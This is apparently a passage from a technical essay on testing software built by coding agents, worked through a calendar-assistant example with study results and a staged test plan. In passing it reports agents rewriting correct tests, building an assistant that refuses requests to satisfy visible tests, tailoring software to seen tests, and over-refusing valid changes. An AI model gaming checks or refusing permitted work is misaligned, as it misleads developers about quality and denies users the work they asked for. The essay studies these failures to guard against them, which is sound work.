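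*Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern for small Python functions. The method has a model write several programs for the same task and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. With ten GPT-4o programs per task, raising the number of test inputs from 100 to 10,000 increased the share of faulty tasks detected only from 68% to 74%. With 1,000 inputs, going from two programs to ten increased it from 40% to 72%. Each extra program gives the model another chance to interpret the task correctly, whereas extra inputs only test the programs it has already written.

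### Ways to make the test independent of the code

The easiest way to reduce *s* is to write the tests in a fresh context, where the model sees the specification but not the code. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs that five models had written for short programming tasks, leaving out the faults that were easiest to detect. Tests written after the faulty code detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% for tests written from the task description before any code existed. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the bias that came from writing the code first.

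This seems to conflict with the poor result for test-driven development, in which agents are also supposed to write tests first. But Konstantinou and colleagues counted how many faults the tests detected, whereas Luu counted correct programs. Luu's agents also wrote tests and code in one continuous session, so a mistake in a test could carry over into the code. Yossi Kreinin, one of Luu's readers, suggested another reason, that programmers know less about which cases will be hard before they write the code.

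Most faults still go undetected with a fresh context, and poor inputs are only one reason. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* examined test suites that contained inputs known to trigger the faults in model-written code.

The corrected test suites in this 2026 paper detected at most about 30% of the faults, even when the model also had a written description of the intended behaviour. The inputs reached the faults, but the expected results were either too weak or wrong.

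#### Another model

A developer can also have a different model write the tests. Holloway, Wang and colleagues (2026) present one such method, X-PBT, in *Can LLMs Test Their Own Code?* They ran model-written property-based tests on programs that Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5.1 had written for two benchmarks of short Python tasks, using only programs that had passed their unit tests. Between 2.8% and 15.3% of these programs failed. On one benchmark, 3.6% to 7.4% of the programs that had also passed a hidden test suite still failed a property.

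In a manual audit, 26% of these failures exposed bugs in the benchmarks' own reference solutions. If that share holds for every model, and the tested programs have the same bugs as the reference solutions, then 0.7% to 4.0% of the programs that passed their unit tests were faulty in this way. Each remaining failure could be a fault in the program or a mistake in the property, so the true rate of faulty programs lies between those figures and the full failure rates of 2.8% to 15.3%.

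Holloway and colleagues also rotated which model wrote the properties, and concluded that a model's bias towards its own code did not explain the failure rates. But rotating the models cannot show how many misreadings they share, because a shared misreading produces no failure.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) had agents write a complete missile-launch decision program from a specification that researchers had given to human programmers in the 1980s. The agents used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of their programs passed an initial screening. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million random inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

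Using several models still helped. When three programs voted on each answer, the average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 to 131. A second model lowers *s*, but it is given the same ambiguous sentence as the first and can misinterpret it in the same way.

#### Another wording of the specification

An older method, from Wang and Zhu's *Validating LLM-Generated Programs with Metamorphic Prompt Testing* (2024), rewords the prompt, on the principle that prompts with the same meaning should produce programs with the same behaviour. Wang and Zhu asked GPT-4 to paraphrase a task, generated a program from each paraphrase, and ran these and the original program on 20 generated inputs. They reported the original program as faulty if more than half of the others each differed from it on at least one input.

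GPT-4 wrote faulty programs for 24 of 164 tasks. With five prompts, the method detected 18 of these (75%) and wrongly flagged 12 of the 140 correct programs as faulty (8.6%). Repeating the same prompt instead of paraphrasing it detected only 58% of the faulty programs. GPT-4 is now an old model and the tasks are short, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

Most of the missed faults were missed because the paraphrases were nearly identical and all the programs implemented the same wrong interpretation of the task. The false alarms came from paraphrases that changed the task. For example, one task was to remove every number that occurs more than once, which turns [1, 2, 2, 3] into [1, 3]. GPT-4 paraphrased this as eliminating duplicates, which most programmers would take to mean returning [1, 2, 3].

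#### Another source of truth

Testing with a fresh context, a second model or a paraphrase still relies on the developer's description. If the description omits something, the tests need information from another source, such as an existing program, a log of what users accepted, or a person who knows what the software is for.

In *Extracting Reliable Software from Unreliable Machines*, Keefer (2026) describes asking a model for a fast program to pack items into as few bins as possible. The model wrote a quick method that gives nearly the best answer, but Keefer wanted the best one. A property that compares the program's answers with those of a slow, exact solver would have made this requirement explicit and exposed the difference. No one but Keefer could have been certain of it from reading the prompt.

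### From a compression format to ordinary requests

Zstd is a favourable case for any testing method because its specification is exact and a valid compressed file has one correct output. Luu removed a hidden test that depended on an ambiguity in the specification, but a calendar assistant has to handle the ambiguous requests its users type. Keefer, who works for the testing company Antithesis, also concedes that the examples in the talk had specifications that were easy to express, and calls messier software an open question.

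Luu also tried a task with a messier specification, the board game Guards of Atlantis 2. Players have to take some of its rules literally and interpret others by common sense, and the rulebook does not specify which. He supplied an unofficial FAQ and other material, but agents scored about zero in every programming language. While building his own version with older models, he had seen them change correct tests into incorrect ones while trying to make the rules consistent. He trusts that version mainly because another person had built one separately, and comparing the two exposed about ten bugs in each.

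A calendar assistant is simpler than that game, and models know far more about appointments than about the game's rules. But the comparison suggests that *s* will be higher for ordinary requests than for Zstd, and that a developer will gain more by writing down what "next Saturday" means than by asking for another thousand tests.

The mistakes in the Zstd tests came from how agents choose test data, so they are likely to recur in tests of a calendar assistant. If a test sends random strings of words, the equivalent of random bytes, the assistant replies that it does not understand and the test passes. A test that uses "Book the dentist on 7/12" can reveal an assistant that confuses the day with the month, but one that uses "12/12" cannot, because that date, like a palindrome, is the same when reversed. If the events in a test are identical, like the four identical streams, the calendar looks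 right even when the assistant moves the wrong one. A developer can describe such cases in a few lines of the prompt, which is closer to Luu's skill than to "Use property-based testing".

The middling result for metamorphic testing is less likely to carry over to software that takes natural-language requests. An agent building a decoder can work out the correct output for a small file from the specification, so checking a relation between two outputs adds little. For many calendar requests, the agent can't work out a correct output to check against. Nobody appears to have tested whether agents would choose better relations for such requests.

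Comparing several programs would also work differently for natural-language requests. Valentin and colleagues can guarantee that disagreement indicates a fault because each of their tasks has one correct answer for every input. If two agents' calendar assistants disagree about "next Saturday", the developer has found that the specification doesn't define the phrase, and can add a definition before either agent writes another test.

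## Which faults do both methods miss, and what other checks can find them?

Suppose the developer of the calendar assistant wrote down that "next Friday" means the Friday of the following week. On Monday 7 December 2026, that is 18 December, but the assistant always books 11 December. The equivalence test passes because rewording the request gives the same wrong date, and the reversal test passes because cancelling the lunch restores the original calendar. A generator that starts from 18 December and words it as "next Friday" would expose the fault, unless its phrases are based on the same misreading.

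Relations and generated properties also tend to miss requests that can reasonably be read in two ways, requests that no generator produces, requirements that nobody stated, effects that the test doesn't observe, and assistants that pass tests by refusing requests. Each needs a different kind of check.

### Errors that agree with themselves

An assistant could store every event an hour late and subtract the hour when it answers questions. If a user booked a dentist appointment for 3pm and then asked when it was, the assistant would answer "3pm". The fault would appear only when another program opened the calendar and showed 4pm.

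*TinyMonOS* (Monperrus, 2026) describes a fault of this kind in a small operating system that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote along with its own compiler and assembler. The assembler dropped a constant from one multiplication instruction, so compiled programs calculated the wrong positions in arrays. A test kept passing because the code used the same wrong formula to write the array and to read it back. The fault appeared only when a compiled program read an array that Linux had written.

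A tester can do the same with the calendar by creating events in an ordinary calendar program and asking the assistant about them, then having the assistant book events and checking them in that program. The tester can also use an existing date library as a second implementation for phrases such as "the last Friday of the month". The library is less useful for "next Friday", because it may follow a different convention or make the same mistake as the assistant.

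Tests that replay earlier behaviour are no better at finding consistent errors. Botium, a widely used tool for testing conventional chatbots, sends stored sentences and compares the replies with a list of expected ones. Charm extends it with reworded sentences. A newer tool, CTG, runs the chatbot and stores its replies as the expected ones. Rapisarda, Clerissi and colleagues (2025), in *Test Case Generation for Dialogflow Task-Based Chatbots*, compared the three tools on seven chatbots that handle tasks such as reserving rooms. They classified 95% of CTG's tests as correct, against 82% of Charm's and 61% of Botium's. However, they inspected only the tests that failed, so a test that had recorded a wrong reply counted as correct if the chatbot kept giving that reply. CTG's tests killed 57% of mutants, compared with 47% for Botium and 45% for Charm.

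To find out that 11 December is wrong, someone has to say what the user meant. A developer can have people label a sample of real requests with the right action. In a sample of 200, a fault that affects 2% of requests has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, but one that affects 0.1% has only an 18% chance.

Labels can also be wrong. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, had two people judge 120 conversations between language-model agents and simulated airline and shop customers. They judged whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change the customer's data or leave it alone. They disagreed on at least one of these questions in 62 conversations. People who only have to name an event and a date should agree more often, and when they don't, the request is probably ambiguous.

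### Requests with two fair readings

If the developer has set no convention for "next Saturday", the assistant should ask which date the user means, but one that picks 12 December every time still satisfies all the relations. *Automated Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (Clerissi and Micucci, 2026) explains that conventional chatbots can ask for a missing detail with a question such as "On which date?". Here the user has given a date, but the assistant has to notice that it is unclear.

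A simulated user, which is a language model playing the part of a person, makes this testable. The tester runs the same opening sentence twice, each time with a different hidden goal:

| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | Book lunch with Ana next Saturday | Book lunch with Ana next Saturday |
| Date the simulated user wants | 12 December | 19 December |
| Assistant that always picks 12 December | Passes | Fails |
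| Assistant that asks which Saturday | Passes | Passes |

The simulated user answers the assistant's questions according to the hidden goal, and the test compares the final calendar with that goal. An assistant that asks about everything would pass this test, so the suite also needs clear requests, such as "Book lunch with Ana on Saturday 12 December at 1pm", where a question about the date counts as a fault.

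Simulated users are easier to deal with than people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 of them with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information up front and pushed back less often when a conversation went wrong. A simulated user that volunteers "next Saturday, the 12th" would remove the ambiguity being tested, so the tester should use a fixed opening sentence and let the model write only the answers to the software's questions.

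The mismatch also varies with task difficulty and dialect. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users made agents look worse than they were on difficult tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. The study has no example of a user typing "half three", but a simulated user that writes standard American English probably wouldn't use the phrase.

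Developers can check whether a simulated user follows its instructions, as *UserProxyBench* (2026) does, but a simulator could follow them perfectly and still not behave like a person.

### Requests that no generator produces

A user types "Push my three o'clock back a bit". If no phrase list contains "a bit", no generated test will include the request.

Chatbot test tools have this limitation because they build their tests from the sentences the developer supplied to train the chatbot. In the comparison by Rapisarda and colleagues, Botium's and Charm's tests used only 26% of the specific values, such as appointment types, that the chatbots could recognise, and CTG's used 47%. The tools often failed to trigger the replies that chatbots give when they don't understand.

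Tests can also miss faults that appear only in long conversations. Clerissi, Masserini and colleagues planted faults in three more chatbots for *Towards Multi-Platform Mutation Testing of Task-based Chatbots* (2025), and Botium's tests detected between 43% and 77% of the mutants. One mutant of a food-ordering chatbot no longer asked for an address after the customer had chosen home delivery. Botium missed it because no test continued the conversation after choosing home delivery. Clerissi and Micucci have planned a much larger comparison, with five tools and 45 chatbots, but they don't appear to have published any results yet.

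Once people use the assistant, its logs can reveal some of the faults that both methods miss. Users seldom report a fault, but they may undo a change within a minute, repeat a request in other words or edit the event by hand. When one of these signs leads to a real failure, the developer can write a rule that covers many requests instead of a fixture that covers one. For "a bit", the rule could be that pushing any event back a bit moves it later on the same day without changing its length or any other event.

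Similarly, Monperrus reports that when a slow test of the whole system exposed a fault, the agent building the operating system added a quick test for that class of fault. But it didn't always do so, and it never strengthened the array test that had missed the multiplication error.

Logs show a failure only after a user has suffered it. They also under-represent failures that nobody notices at the time. A user who trusts the reply "Done" may not learn that a dentist appointment is on the wrong day until they miss it.

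### Requirements that nobody wrote down

A user says "Share my work calendar with Ana", and the assistant gives Ana access. She can open the calendar through a direct link, but it never appears in her list of calendars. This is clearly a fault, but neither the specification nor the tests cover her list.

*SWEeper-Bench* (Yao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how well coding agents find such faults. It used 200 faults, taken from real repairs to 200 open-source web applications, that each appear only after a series of user actions. An agent received the code, a running copy of the application and a request that named only an area of the application, such as "Find and fix issues in Focalboard's board sharing and membership". A separate agent then operated the repaired application in a browser to check that the fault was gone and that nearby features still worked.

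Grok 4.6, the best of 15 agents, passed 59.0% of the tasks. Agents could usually repair a fault once it was described to them. Five agents that passed 35.0% to 51.5% of the tasks with the vague request passed at least 96% when the prompt described the fault. On average across 14 agents, 75.4% of attempts reached the feature that contained the fault, but only 50.0% identified the faulty behaviour.

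In Focalboard, a project management program, a shared board never appears in the recipient's sidebar, a fault similar to the one with Ana's calendar. Yao and colleagues examined runs by four agents, all of which saw the empty sidebar. Two fixed it, and GPT-6 Astra moved on to other faults. Claude Opus 5 decided that the behaviour was intended because the existing unit tests expected no change to the sidebar. In agent-built software, the agent that forgot the requirement may also have written those tests.

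Agents also need to be told to use the application. Without the instruction to test in a browser, GLM 5.3 opened one in only 6 of 200 tasks, and its pass rate fell from 43.5% to 31.5%. The benchmark scores one known fault per application, so it doesn't show how many of an agent's other changes were unnecessary.

Agents can judge stated features more reliably. In *You Don't Know Until You Click* (Bian, Lin and colleagues, 2025), an agent operated 49 applications made by an AI app builder, and its verdicts on individual test cases matched those of human testers 92% of the time. The agent derived its test cases from the list of required features, so a requirement missing from the list would probably go untested.

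#### Testing agents that take requests

Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecOps*, tested software much closer to the calendar assistant: five language-model agents that handle email, manage files or answer questions about company policy. Their system, also called SpecOps, uses several specialised agents to design a scenario, set up the accounts and files, type the request into the agent under test, and examine the result.

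In 99 tests, SpecOps reported 164 real bugs and raised 15 false alarms. It missed 26 bugs that human reviewers noticed in the same runs. This count excludes bugs that the tests never triggered.

One agent signed an email reply "[your name]". SpecOps can catch this without a written rule against placeholders because it looks for broad kinds of trouble, such as unreasonable departures from the expected behaviour, poor results, false reports to the user or a need for too much help. The drawback is that a model has to decide what is unreasonable.

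The testing agents also make mistakes. Ahmed and colleagues sorted these into actions that contradict the purpose of the test, references to screen elements that don't exist, calls to the wrong tools, steps that look plausible but can't work, unsound checks, and other mistakes. They counted 34 in SpecOps and 171 in AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent given the same job. In one test, AutoGPT had to check whether a file assistant could make a backup. When the assistant failed, AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself. An agent testing the calendar assistant could likewise move the dentist appointment itself and then find it in the right place, even though the assistant hadn't moved it.

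### Effects outside the test's view

Suppose the assistant moves a meeting with Ana to Thursday but emails her an invitation for Wednesday. The user's calendar and the assistant's reply to the user are both correct, so a test that checks only those will pass.

Many tests check even less. Clerissi and colleagues planted a fault in a rock, paper, scissors chatbot so that a user who typed "Paper" got the reply "You chose None". Botium passed the chatbot because it had correctly recognised that the user was making a choice. When Ahmed and colleagues had a language model write test scripts for the five agents, the scripts left out 90 necessary checks, mostly because they relied on the agent's own account of what it had done. SpecOps uses a separate agent to check for the effect itself, for instance by looking in the sent mail folder.

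Waiting for error messages is not enough, because 45 of the 113 faults that Monperrus counted in the operating system itself produced no error. The agent ran its four scripted test suites 125 times, but they were the first to reveal only 25 of 127 faults, a total that includes faults in the tests. Compiler errors and the agent's own reading of its code revealed most of the others. A compiler helps less with a calendar assistant, because code that creates an invitation for the wrong day can still compile.

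The operating system sent all its text output, including crash reports, to one serial port, where the tests could read it. Similarly, the developer of the calendar assistant can route calendar changes, emails and notifications through one logged interface. A test can then check that the assistant sent exactly one invitation, addressed to Ana, with the same start time as the event. This covers only the effects that pass through the interface, so a person or agent has to log in as Ana to learn what she sees.

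### Relations that a refusal can satisfy

A building agent that can see the relations may satisfy them by making the assistant refuse requests. If two wordings give different results, the agent can make the assistant answer "Sorry, I can't do that" to both. If the assistant sometimes damages other events, refusing more requests also reduces the damage. The difference relation catches an assistant that refuses everything, but not one that refuses only requests outside the tests the agent can see.

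A cheap check needs one extra label per request: whether the calendar should change. Im used this idea for the airline and shop agents. Applied to the calendar, it gives four outcomes:

| | Calendar changed | Calendar did not change |
|---|---|---|
| Request calls for a change | Expected change | Needless refusal |
| Request does not call for a change | Forbidden change | Correct refusal or answer |

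The check needs no model and treats needless refusals as failures. It should run at the end of the conversation, so an assistant isn't penalised for asking a sensible question first.

Im's experiments also show why testers need to count both forbidden changes and rejections of valid requests. Without safeguards, agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of conversations. Adding a model that reviewed each change before it was made, along with steps to correct or block the change, did not significantly reduce that rate. In the conversations Im traced, the reviewer rejected valid requests because the summary it received omitted facts such as the order's status.

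The four-way check can miss wrong details. If the software moves a dentist appointment to the wrong Thursday, the check still counts that as an expected change. In the labelled conversations, people found 53 wrong decisions about whether to change the data. The check caught 24 of them, while a comparison with the correct final data caught 40. The developer therefore also needs some cases labelled with the correct final data, and should keep part of the set hidden from the agent, since agents may tailor the software to tests they can see.

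### What a model judge can and cannot decide

"How does my Thursday look?" has many good answers, and comparing calendars doesn't help because answering it shouldn't change anything. Developers often ask a language model to pass or fail each answer. The model can check thousands of answers, which no person would do.

The evidence on whole conversations is discouraging. Im's main judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave the same verdict twice on 98.2% of 2,160 conversations. But its verdicts on whether the agent had handled the task correctly matched the human labels in only an estimated 58.4% of conversations, compared with 56.8% for a rule that passes every conversation. In the labelled sample, agents had made 11 forbidden changes, and the judge passed all 11, even with the policy document in its prompt. It apparently treated the polite endings of these conversations as a sign of success.

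A stronger model helped, but without the policy document even the strongest judge passed 6 of the 11 forbidden changes. With the document, it caught all 11 but also failed most of the conversations that people had judged correct.

Judging the action instead of the conversation doesn't fully solve this. *AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) had six models score function calls chosen by other models, then compared their scores with those of a rule-based program that had the right calls. On difficult requests, when the judges couldn't see the right calls, their match with the program was mostly between 77% and 82%, on a scale where 100% is perfect and unrelated scores average 50%. Pooling all six judges was no better than using the best one, which suggests that they made the same mistakes.

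Showing a judge the right calls can even make it less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement fell by 3.9 percentage points, partly because it penalised calls made in a different order even when they had the same effect. Such a judge might fail the calendar assistant for moving an appointment by deleting it and creating it again at the new time.

The best result comes from judges that had grading notes. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports agreement with a human rater of κ = 0.84 to 0.92 (1 is perfect agreement), although it counted ambiguous cases as agreement. The studies differ too much to show that the notes improved agreement. Still, a narrow question such as "Does this reply list the dentist at 3:30pm and lunch with Ana at 1pm, and nothing else?" should be easier to judge than a broad one such as "Did the assistant do well?" The program can fill in the events from the calendar, so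 nobody has to write the notes by hand.

### A test plan for the calendar assistant

The following plan combines these checks for a small team. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Checks | What the building agent sees | What people review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before coding | Written conventions and 300 labelled requests | The conventions and 100 requests | Every label |
| After each change | Fixtures, general conditions and a few relations | All tests and results | Inputs that the tests discard |
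| Every night | Generated requests, sequences and the other relations | A description of each confirmed fault | A random sample of violations, and every damaged event |
| Before release | The 200 hidden requests, simulated users and agents that operate the application | Nothing until the run is over | Every failure and some of the passes |
| After release | Corrections in the logs | Some of the new relations | A random sample of conversations |

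Before coding starts, the developer asks 30 people to write ten requests each, without showing them any examples. Some of these people should be from Dublin if the assistant will have users there. For each request, two labellers independently record the event, the new time, whether the calendar should change and whether the assistant should ask a question. At one minute per request, the labelling takes ten hours in total for both people. Where the labellers disagree, the developer either adds a convention or decides that the assistant should ask a question. All ten requests from one person go into the same group, so that the hidden 200 requests come from people whose phrasing the agent has never seen.

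The quick tests run after each change, and the agent can use them freely. Before relying on any test, the developer plants the eight faults from the table of relations above and confirms that the suite detects each one. This check is needed because test code can be faulty too. Of the 127 faults that Monperrus counted, 12 were in the tests and their tools, including commands that printed a success message after an earlier step had failed. A test that crashes or gives no result should count as a failure.

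Someone other than the building agent writes the phrase lists for the nightly tests. If the assistant calls a language model, the tests check violated relations with the repeated runs described earlier, but a single damaged event fails the night's run. A person confirms the fault and tells the agent, for example, "The assistant does not understand times given as half past an hour", without passing on the failing sentence. This makes it harder for the agent to add a special case for that sentence.

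Before release, the 200 hidden requests give a direct estimate of how often the assistant fails. If it gets 10 wrong, the failure rate is about 5%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 9%. The uncertainty is somewhat larger than this because each person wrote several requests. Simulated users then test ambiguous opening requests with two hidden goals, and an agent operates the application from two accounts to see what Ana receives. A model judge checks only the free-text replies, comparing them with facts from the calendar. People read every reply the judge fails and 50 that it passes, because otherwise no one would notice the replies it wrongly passed.

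If the developer uses the hidden failures to improve the assistant, those 200 requests are no longer a fair test of the next version. The developer then moves them to the visible set and collects new ones. After release, replacements can come from users' logs, with their permission. When a user has to correct the assistant's response to "Push my three o'clock back a bit", a person decides what the assistant should have done, writes the rule, and adds the new phrase to the generator.
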